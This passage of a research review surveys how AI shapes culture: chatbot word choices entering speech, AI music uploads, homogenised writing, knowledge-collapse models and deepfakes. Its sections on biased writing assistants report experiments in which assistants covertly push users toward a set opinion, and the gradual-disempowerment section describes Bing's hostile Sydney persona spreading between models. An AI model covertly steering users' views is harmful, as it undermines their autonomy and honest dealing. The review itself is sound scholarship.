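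The effect is similar in size to what other researchers have found when two people talk to each other, but a chatbot talks to far more people. A teacher who likes the word "meticulous" may pass it on to a few classes, while ChatGPT's word choices reach hundreds of millions of people. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of speakers, in which a heavily connected source spread its preferred word much further than an ordinary speaker did, even to people who had no direct contact with the source.

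Because the experiment used random assignment, its result can't be explained by the chatbot using words its partners already preferred. It covers only a few minutes, though, and the podcast data, which cover years, don't show who learned what from whom. Together they make it likely that chatbots have changed how some people speak, but so far researchers have found this change in a small number of words, most of which have ordinary substitutes.

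In a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) are more cautious about the cause. They compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, mostly from 2019 to 2021 and from 2023 to 2025, with the same number of episodes from each podcast in both periods. Twenty words that earlier research had linked to AI became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while 87 synonyms showed no clear change as a group.

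Use of "delve" rose by 47% in this sample, close to the figure from the larger study, but the increase was not statistically significant. The word is so rare in speech that it occurred only about 30 times in the earlier period and 50 times in the later one. "Realm", another word that AI systems supposedly overuse, became less common. "Align" became more common, perhaps because podcast guests were discussing whether AI systems are aligned with human values.

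Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise, since many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT and the models may only have amplified the trend. The larger study, by Yakura and colleagues, addresses this objection with a synthetic control, which compares each word with others that had been following the same trend. The comparison would be misleading if ChatGPT had also changed the use of those other words, which Yakura and colleagues cannot entirely rule out.

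### A strategy that people learned from machines

Some habits people pick up from AI, such as saying "delve" instead of "explore", don't improve their skills, but professional Go players improved after AlphaGo appeared. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) examines when people adopt a machine's strategy and keep using it after the machine is gone.

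Researchers designed a game in which players made ten moves through a network of points, winning or losing points on each move. A player who always took the best immediate reward could win 200 points per move, or 2,000 in all. A player who accepted three early losses of 50 could reach a part of the network with rewards of 400 and win up to 2,650. The researchers expected people to miss this strategy because most dislike losses and plan only a few steps ahead. A simple AI system found it after a few minutes of training.

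The experiment had 1,155 human participants in 30 groups. Each group had five generations of eight players, and in half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve four networks, copied the moves and then tried on their own.

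Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. At least one person in each of these groups then mastered the strategy, and in 9 of the 15 groups people passed it down to the last generation. Every network was new, so players could not rely on memorised moves, and in each generation about 30 to 50% of them could explain in writing why accepting losses was worthwhile.

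The researchers propose three conditions for this kind of lasting change:

- **Difficulty of discovery.** People must be unlikely to find the strategy themselves. In pilot experiments, they found easier strategies without help.
- **Ease of learning.** People must be able to learn the strategy and pass it on. In the pilots, strategies with long, exact sequences of moves died out.
- **A visible advantage.** People must be able to see that the strategy works better. In a computer simulation, machines had no lasting effect when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer.

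AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not meet the second condition. Scientists use its predictions, but according to the paper, they had not gained new intuitions from it as Go players had from AlphaGo. If the program disappeared, scientists would lose most of the ability it gave them.

Players could see that one strategy had earned more points than another, but much of culture has no score, and people can't compare two styles of poetry or two ways of raising a child so easily. The game's design also favoured the machine's strategy, because the researchers removed the roughly 9% of networks in which taking the best immediate reward worked better. The experiment therefore shows that people can adopt a useful machine discovery, but it doesn't show how often they will come across one. The spread of the word "delve" shows that people also adopt machine variants that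 have no such advantage.

### What machines produce and what people play

The French streaming service Deezer has measured how much of its new music is AI-generated, using a detector that looks for the usually inaudible traces that music generators leave in the sound. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 fully AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer also sells the detector, so it has an interest in those figures. Deezer does not count tracks that musicians made with some help from AI, which are harder to detect, so AI's part in new music is larger than its count.

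Deezer received 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. By November, the number had passed 50,000, or 34% of uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. In June 2026, it was about 90,000, and on peak days more than half of all new tracks were entirely AI-generated.

Yet these tracks make up only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If the same is true now, real listening to AI music makes up as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on the service.

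Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few subscribers come across them by accident. Their low share of listening therefore doesn't show that people have compared the songs and rejected the AI ones. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a human one in a blind test. The share might be much higher on a service that recommended AI music freely. Even on Deezer, it has grown from about 0.5% in November 2025.

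AI music can also reach many listeners while making up a small share of what they play. Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* reports that 57% of the subscribers who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their library. The figure was 43% in June, according to Deezer (2026). In a survey, 74% of streaming users believed that their playlists contained no AI music. These are different groups of people, but many listeners probably have AI music without knowing it, though one such song among hundreds may not matter much to them.

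Deezer also plans to remove AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. Listeners will be able to exclude AI music from searches (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). AI has greatly increased the variation in recorded music, but Deezer and its listeners still decide most of what survives on the service.

Word counts give a rougher idea of AI's part in writing. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" appeared about 22 times per million words in 2024 and 15 times in early 2025 in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Scientists could have used AI less or deleted a suspicious word, or newer models could have used it less. Researchers can use such counts to detect AI's influence on a body of text, but not to measure how much of the text AI wrote.

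### Whether culture could come to suit AI systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace them in each. Its argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A sect that forbids its members to have children shrinks when it stops attracting converts. An ideology can do terrible harm, but it tends to disappear if it ruins the communities that hold it. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence on people a real but imperfect protection against harmful ideas.

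AI could weaken people's influence over culture by taking over the roles they play in it. If chatbots could preserve a sect's teachings, improve them and explain them to anyone who asked, the teachings could survive without a community of believers. Ideas might then spread because they are easy for AI systems to process and pass on, or because they benefit those systems, whether or not they are good for people. Musicians and writers might start to create work for AI systems, much as some already create work to suit ranking programs.

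Speed is a separate danger in this argument. An AI system could try thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep the ones that spread best. People took years to learn to recognise spam and online propaganda, and they might not have that long to learn about each new kind of manipulation. The danger could exist even if ideas still had to appeal to people.

The main example Kulveit and colleagues give of culture that suits machines is Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text companies used to train later models. Some of these models, including ones from other companies, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The researchers regard Sydney as an early case of a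 cultural pattern that spread because machines could easily reproduce it, although it did little harm.

The Sydney example supports only part of the claim. A pattern of behaviour passed from one AI system to others through their training data, but this happened in large part because people found Sydney funny or alarming and kept writing about it. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour, which has limited its spread.

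Evidence supports the early steps of the argument. Machines produce a great deal of new culture, people learn words and strategies from them, and ranking programs influence what people find. It is still conjecture that ideas will circulate among AI systems without needing people, that selection will favour what benefits those systems, and that people will be unable to stop it. In the cases described here, people still strongly influenced selection. They made Sydney famous, kept most AI songs off Deezer's playlists and came to see "delve" as a sign of machine writing.

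Such corrections may work less well for changes that people don't notice. "Meticulous" and "showcase" stayed in use, and hardly anyone in the picture game noticed the chatbot's choice of words. Culture can also drift from people's interests in a simpler way, even if nothing about the change benefits the machines. Companies train chatbots on users' ratings and design ranking programs to hold attention, and Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this could favour highly believable myths over accurate but duller accounts.

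Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the more extreme one, most culture passes between AI systems, and people can neither understand nor influence it. In the milder one, human musicians and writers could flourish while AI produced most of what people watched, read and heard. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the milder outcome would obviously be bad in itself, but they expect that people would find it harder to change course if the culture around them began to harm them.

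## When AI influence on culture counts as a loss

Words go out of use, recipes change, and most people find their parents' music dated. Usually nobody is worse off. If some people now say "delve" because of a chatbot, that is no more a loss in itself than people once saying "groovy" because of the radio.

In one hypothetical case, a chatbot coins the word "snoffle" for a nap taken to avoid work. A student starts to say it, and by spring half her class does too. In another, the student's aunt, who is undecided about the death penalty, writes a post about it with an assistant that finishes her sentences. The company behind the assistant has set it to argue against the death penalty but hasn't told her. By the time she finishes the post, she is mildly opposed.

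Four tests could explain why the aunt's case seems more worrying. An influence might count as a loss if it reduces a group's variety, if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, if the people it affects would reject it once they knew about it, or if it gives a few firms control over what others say and think.

### Measuring variety

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what a group writes, makes or believes. The simplest way to measure it in writing is to divide the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The dog chased the other dog" has six words, four of them different, so it scores 0.67. This measure does not detect when two essays make the same point in different words.

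To compare meanings, researchers have a language model turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and –1 if they are opposite. For example, the cosine for the short lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) is about 0.71. They average the cosine over all pairs of texts to measure how alike a group's writing is.

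*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) used this measure on short texts by 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each person wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group had an autocomplete tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words whenever they paused. Its most common suggestions for the food and festival tasks included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

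The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a small to moderate increase compared with how much the pairs varied. Texts also became more alike within each country. Using AI moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than it moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing.

The researchers also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. It was right 91% of the time for texts written without AI and 84% of the time for texts written with it. For the emails alone, which give little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. It would have scored about 55% by guessing "India" every time. Better grammar does not seem to explain the change, because the AI tool reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

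The participants were paid to write a few sentences for strangers, and they might take more care to sound like themselves in a letter to a friend. But *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews similar results from other kinds of writing. College application essays written by language models vary less than human ones and resemble essays by affluent applicants. Style has also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals, although these trends could have causes besides AI.

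Sourati and colleagues trace the problem partly to how companies build these models. A language model learns to predict the next word, which favours common phrasing over rare. Companies then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful but reduces the variety of its style.

### How each person can gain while the group loses

A writer who accepts a chatbot's suggestion often ends up with a better text. Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had access to AI ideas, but the stories were also more alike (summarised in Liapis and Panagopoulos, *Technohybridism*, 2026). Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found something similar in brainstorming. According to Sourati and colleagues, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas and more detailed ones, but these varied less in meaning than the ideas of people working without it.

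Suppose five farmers' crops have the same disease. Each farmer tries a different remedy, with an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one remedy works is 97%, and the other farmers can then copy it. Now suppose a chatbot recommends the same remedy to all five, and it has a 70% chance of working. Each farmer's own remedy is now more likely to work, but the chance that anyone finds a cure has fallen to 70%. A farmer who ignored the chatbot to help the group would be choosing a remedy with only a 50% chance of working.

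AI influence on culture counts as a loss only when people can gain from trying different things. If doctors already know the right dose of a drug, nobody benefits when they prescribe different doses. For problems without a known solution, Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research by Hong and Page showing that a varied group can do better than a group of individually more able people who think alike.

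Variety therefore has to be judged across the group, and in both invented cases the effect depends on what other people do. "Snoffle" adds a word to the language if people keep their other words for a nap, but leaves it with fewer if it replaces a dozen local ones. We can't judge much from the aunt's change of mind alone, but if a million people changed their minds in the same way, their country would have a narrower range of opinion. That could still be an improvement. For example, children would be safer if everyone stopped believing that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles.

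Some homogenisation is also reversible. Developers can train models to match the range of human answers, and users can ask for several approaches or give a model more varied examples. Sourati and colleagues doubt that such methods go far enough, because they may change a model's wording without giving it the experiences that make people differ. For example, a model told to write like a fisherman from Kerala may produce a stereotype.

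Using a mix of models is another solution, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports it. In the farmers' case, if five models recommended five independent remedies, each with a 70% chance of working, the chance of a cure would rise to 99.8%. The gain would be smaller if the models had learned from similar text and so tended to recommend the same remedies.

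### When AI makes knowledge less accurate

Accuracy hardly matters for "snoffle", since a word for a nap is neither true nor false. The aunt's opinion is partly a value judgement, but she may have picked up factual claims along with it. In one experiment on biased assistants, the AI completed a sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The US Supreme Court has upheld the death penalty since 1976, so a writer who took the AI's claim for settled law would be mistaken.

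Such mistakes are harder to catch on obscure subjects, where language models are least accurate. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research predicting that the models' confidence does not fall with their accuracy. People also tend to ask about subjects they don't know well enough to check the answer.

Researchers use "knowledge collapse" for a larger version of the problem, in which society gradually loses useful knowledge. In *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), the term means a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use it for a more drastic outcome, in which general knowledge falls to zero. Their mathematical model makes four main assumptions:

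1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge.
2. Learning takes effort and provides both kinds of knowledge. What people learn also adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but each person's contribution is too small for anyone to make an effort for its sake.
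3. General knowledge goes out of date because the world changes. New diseases appear, for example.
4. AI gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge.

More general knowledge gives people more reason to learn, because someone who understands medicine gets more from studying a patient. But people have less reason to learn when AI is more accurate, because they already have good advice about the case.

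The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one generation to the next by the rule 1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + D. Here X′ is the next generation's stock, L is what people's learning adds, and D is how much the world changes. With X and L both at 5 and D at 0.1, the next stock is again 5, so learning replaces what goes out of date. If AI reduces L to 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3. It would level off at 3.9 if L stayed at 2.5, but L falls further because learning is less worthwhile when there is less general knowledge.

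Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it shrinks. At an elasticity of 4, a 1% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 4%, and a 10% cut reduces it by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the elasticity is below 4, knowledge does not collapse as long as people start with some, however little. Even then, more accurate AI leaves them with less general knowledge than they would otherwise have had.

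The number 4 comes from the case where very little knowledge is left. The effort needed to keep the stock from shrinking is then proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X falls to a hundredth of its former value, the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose falls only to a hundredth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a millionth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

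Above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is moderately accurate, a society keeps a high level of knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. If the AI's accuracy exceeds a higher threshold, every society eventually loses its general knowledge. Better sharing of what people learn raises this threshold, but slowly. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in sharing raises it by only roughly the same fixed amount.

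In this model, even when the elasticity is below 4, people's long-run welfare falls once AI passes a certain level of accuracy, provided a mild further condition holds. Beyond that level, better advice about their own cases no longer makes up for the general knowledge they have lost.

### How much weight the knowledge-collapse model can bear

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that its central result depends on an elasticity it doesn't measure, and nobody knows whether that elasticity is above or below 4 for real people. The answer probably differs between fields. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, cites professions with mandatory training as a case where learning falls less. For example, a medical student has to pass anatomy even if an AI system could answer every question for her.

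The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is the weakest of the four. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes it as increasingly hard to defend, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. They also study a version of their model in which AI generates some knowledge without human effort. In that version, general knowledge never falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level unless what AI produces can fully replace what people would have learned.

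The model also assumes that each generation chooses its effort once and is then replaced by the next. Robbins objects to this in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, arguing that including overlapping generations would change the model's main results about stability. For example, the model leaves out a grandmother who can mend a net and may teach her grandson even if he would rather ask a chatbot.

Researchers have found some evidence of the first step towards collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, because people took their questions to AI instead. On Wikipedia, people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Anyone can find an answer posted on Stack Overflow, but a chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked. The site had probably already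 answered some of the missing questions, though, so losing those would do little harm. Neither case shows that programmers or readers now know less.

Model collapse is a different process that affects AI systems, not people. It happens when developers train a model on text that other models wrote. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions an obscure saint, and the next model is trained on a sample of 500 sentences. The sample has a 61% chance of leaving the saint out. If it does, neither the new model nor any model trained only on its output can mention him. Rare material disappears first, and over many rounds the text becomes more uniform or degenerates into nonsense.

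Developers can prevent model collapse. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models did not collapse when developers added machine-written text to the human text they already had, instead of replacing it. Knowledge collapse could happen even if every model trained only on human writing, because it begins when people stop learning. The two can make each other worse. If people write less that is new, developers have less human text for training, and if models can no longer reproduce rare facts, people who rely on those models won't hear of those facts.

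*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects the two through Rogers' paradox, a puzzle about social learning. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads, but as more people copy, fewer keep the shared knowledge up to date. In the simplest case, the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. In the paper's simulation, the paradox also holds for people who copy from AI, but disappears if they work things out for themselves whenever the AI's answer fails. This works only when people can tell that an answer has failed. A farmer can see that his crop is still dying, but a voter may never learn that an argument was wrong.

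### Influence that people would reject

If the student learned that a chatbot had coined "snoffle", she would probably laugh and keep using it. Her aunt would have more reason to mind, because she wanted help with her sentences and the company used the opportunity to change her opinion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others with one set up to argue that it is bad. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

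Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw biased suggestions finished almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. The average would change by half a point if every second person moved one full step, for example from "not sure" to mildly in favour.

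People's views shifted even if they did not accept a single suggestion. About three quarters of those who had AI help thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Participants remained about as easy to influence when the researchers added a disclaimer, like those on commercial chatbots, that the AI can make mistakes.

Such a warning may not address the problem, because it is about errors, and a suggestion can be accurate and still mention only one side's arguments. The warning also doesn't include which way the assistant leans.

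The second experiment, with 1,097 people, gives the clearest evidence that opinions changed. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the researchers had asked participants for their views weeks earlier, and that the views of those who wrote without the assistant did not shift.

Unused suggestions may still affect writers because people have to read a suggestion to reject it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, found that suggestions appeared just as writers were forming their ideas and influenced which idea felt natural to pursue next. Writers also put the AI's framing into their own tone and added their own experiences, which may make a borrowed argument feel like their own. The study was not a strict test of cause and effect, but its account suggests the simple precaution of writing down one's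 own thoughts before turning to AI. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, told Science News that he does this.

AI help can also mislead readers about what a writer thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how this help changes the way people perceive writers and their views. If the aunt's post sounds more firmly opposed to the death penalty than she is, her friends may misjudge her even if her opinion hasn't changed.

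These experiments show what an assistant can do when someone deliberately biases it. They don't show that commonly used assistants push people in one direction on the death penalty, or that views picked up this way last until an election.

A test based on what people would reject may miss some losses. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural loss is self-concealing, because culture forms the preferences people use to judge it. People notice when they lose a job, but someone whose values have slowly changed will judge the change by the new values and may approve of it. If we asked the aunt whether she minds after twenty years with the assistant, her answer might not tell us much about whether she had lost anything.

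Sahoo offers no measurements, and the argument would apply to any upbringing. A man whose parents taught him to love opera also judges opera by a taste they gave him. Asking people beforehand what kinds of influence they accept would be better. The aunt could have said, before she started writing, whether she wanted an assistant that favoured one side. Some people also notice cultural influence and resist it, as some speakers may have done with "delve".

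### Control by a few firms

A town with a single newspaper depends on its editor, even if the editor has always been fair. Writing assistants could put a whole country in that position. If ten companies' assistants lean in different directions, their effects on public opinion partly cancel out, but if nearly everyone uses the same assistant, a change in its settings shifts their opinions in the same direction.

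A company can also influence people by what its chatbot mentions, without taking a side. Research on news media has long found that people come to see the issues they hear about most as important. *Narrowing the Horizon* extends this idea to language models and warns that when a few models supply much of what people know, a few institutions, often private companies, decide which knowledge spreads.

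Concentration could also make people less informed, even if no company intends it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and pass the result back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning in every setting, but replacing several of them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. For example, a system trained on reports from fishermen along one coast may show where the cod have gone this year, while a global system may lose that detail by averaging it with reports from elsewhere.

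The number of firms also affects how we judge the two invented cases. It would hardly matter if a single company had introduced "snoffle". But that company could use the same chatbot to spread a political view, and this power is a reason for concern even if the company never uses it.

### What people gain

Autocomplete made the writers in Agarwal's experiment faster as well as more alike. The Indians finished each text in 35% less time and the Americans in 30% less. But the Indians had to rely on autocomplete more. AI wrote about 53% of their text, compared with 42% of the Americans', and each suggestion they accepted helped them less.

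Someone who writes complaints to the council in her third language may care more about AI's help with the writing than about keeping her style. Less experienced workers can gain too. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them background information on customers' problems.

Studies of homogenisation can miss part of this benefit. In Agarwal's experiment, everyone had to write, with or without AI. Outside the laboratory, some people publish essays only because a chatbot can translate them or correct the grammar. Their essays may sound more standard than they would have liked, but without the chatbot, readers would not have heard from them at all. Texts can therefore become more similar on average while a wider range of people publish them.

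The experiments on biased assistants also give some reason for hope. If an assistant's suggestions can move people towards whichever side the researchers choose, an assistant that offered well-supported facts could probably move people towards the truth. The experiments didn't test this, however, and people might resist a correction more than an argument about something on which they have no firm view.

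Suppose a father who fears the measles vaccine asks a chatbot about it, reads the evidence and has his daughter vaccinated. Opinion about vaccines becomes slightly less varied and more accurate, and he would probably be glad to know what changed his mind. The company that runs the chatbot could still change what the chatbot tells the next parent.

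## Why people may come to doubt genuine evidence

AI can affect even people who never use it, by giving them a reason to doubt genuine recordings. They could come to give less weight to all videos, as employers on Freelancer.com did with well-tailored cover letters.

### How a recording loses force

Suppose a video appears online in which a mayor takes an envelope of cash from a builder. A resident of the town had thought there was a 10% chance that this had happened. How much the video should change her mind depends on how much more likely such a video is to appear if the mayor took the money than if he didn't. If he did, there is perhaps a 5% chance that someone filmed it and posted the video. If he didn't, the video is a fake. When a convincing fake requires a film crew and an actor who looks like the mayor, the chance that anyone makes one is perhaps 0.01%. The video is then 500 times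 more likely to appear if the mayor took the money.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply using odds. The resident's 10% probability equals odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 9, or a probability of 500/509, about 98%.

Now suppose anyone can make such a video on a phone in a few minutes, and the chance that someone fakes one rises to 0.5%. The video is then only 10 times as likely to appear if the mayor took the money as if the mayor didn't. The odds become 10 to 9, so the resident, who was nearly certain before, is now only about 53% sure that the mayor took the money, even though the video is genuine and she may never have seen a fake one.

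The loss also depends on what she believed beforehand:

| Her confidence before the video | After it, if fakes are rare (ratio 500) | After it, if fakes are cheap (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 9% |
| 10% | 98% | 53% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 91% |

A video of something she half expected still convinces her, but a video of something she thought very unlikely no longer does.

Her doubt is reasonable if fakes really are that common. But if the true ratio is still 500 and she has only read alarming articles about fakes, she will be 53% confident when she should be 98% confident. If a second person filmed the scene from across the street and the two videos are independent, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 92%. The second video adds little, though, if one forger could have made both.

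Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made recordings, typically of people doing or saying things they never did. Fallis draws on an account by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which a signal carries information by changing how probable something is. When fakes are cheap to make, the mayor's video still raises the resident's confidence from 10% to 53%, so it carries some information, but less than it used to.

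### Recordings as a check on what people say

People usually judge a claim partly by who makes it. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that some evidence is strong enough to persuade people regardless of who presents it, and for decades this included video and audio recordings.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings help to keep people honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie. By 1974, President Richard Nixon had denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up in advance, and his aides had repeated the denial. Then he had to hand over a tape from his own office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

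In 2018, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned. An official in his position today could say that someone had cloned his voice.

Rini thinks the possibility of a recording matters even more than the recordings people actually play. People who know that a camera may have been running have a reason to describe an event accurately, whether or not they are honest by nature. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared, and many observers found Comey more believable because he had told his story knowing that a recording might exist. If liars could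 dismiss any recording as fake, they would have less to fear from one. This loss would be hard to notice because nobody can count the lies that the risk of being recorded used to prevent.

Rini limits the argument to public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record their conversations at home. A genuine recording can also mislead. Abraham Zapruder's film of John F. Kennedy's assassination helped investigators reconcile conflicting eyewitness accounts. But one journalist's theory is that the film also confused them, because they assumed it captured all three shots when the first came before Zapruder started filming.

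Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that this overstates how independent of people recordings ever were. People have long manipulated photographs, and trust in pictures has always depended on social norms about how to make them. Someone who believes a news photograph relies on the photographer not to stage the scene and on the editor not to paint anyone out. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* presents deepfakes as evidence that some people break these norms, and as the latest episode in an old dispute about how much manipulation is acceptable. It adds that the collapse of knowledge that seemed imminent in 2018 has not happened.

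This reply works best for recordings from a known source. If a public broadcaster's crew filmed the mayor, the ratio for their video stays near 500 even when fakes are cheap to make, because the crew could always have hired an actor and were deterred by the risk of losing their jobs. The ratio for the same video from an anonymous account falls to 10.

The loss therefore falls mainly on people without an institution behind them, such as a bystander with a phone. Newcomers on Freelancer.com were in a similar position. Habgood-Coote does not deny that deepfakes are a problem, but sees behind them a wider problem in how societies organise the ways people acquire knowledge.

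### The liar's dividend

The mayor in the example can gain just by reminding people that the video could be fake, without proving that it is. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019.

Dismissing genuine evidence as fake doesn't require AI. In 2017, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". Doubts about a genuine recording can also do harm when the person in it has nothing to hide. In Gabon, a video showed the president in good health, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful military coup.

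Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely denying true stories. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, more than 15,000 American adults learned about a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician called the story false. In one version, he stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another he blamed his opponents. All participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to him.

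The denials helped the politician when participants had read about the remark in text. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response from him said they would not support him, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a denial. Across the experiments, the two versions raised support by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less hostile. Calling the story false helped him more than silence or an apology, and at least as much as a plain denial, so some of the benefit may come simply from denying the story.

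Two of the experiments also included video of the remark. With video, the denials had no clear effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been readier to side with their party, and it used a different pool of participants.

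Schiff and colleagues found that such denials did not reduce trust in the media, although they had expected them to. Trust may already have been too low to fall much further, since only 23 to 33% of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

The experiments predate the video generators people use now. In 2021, politicians gained little by disputing video evidence, probably because people thought video was hard to fake. If people stop believing that, the results for text may better predict what happens with video.

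### A denial that failed in Sudan

Experiments with made-up statements leave out much that people know about real politicians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines a real denial during Sudan's civil war. In 2023, someone leaked a genuine recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others made controversial remarks about the country's 2018 revolution and its political leaders. Ardol claimed that AI had generated it. He added that it had become easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's, apparently alluding to rumours that the paramilitary leader Hemedti had died.

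Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement. About 91% distrusted the statement and 2% believed it. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording seemed too good to be artificial, because three people talked over one another, told inside jokes and used local jargon, which commenters thought AI could not imitate. Others cited Ardol's reputation.

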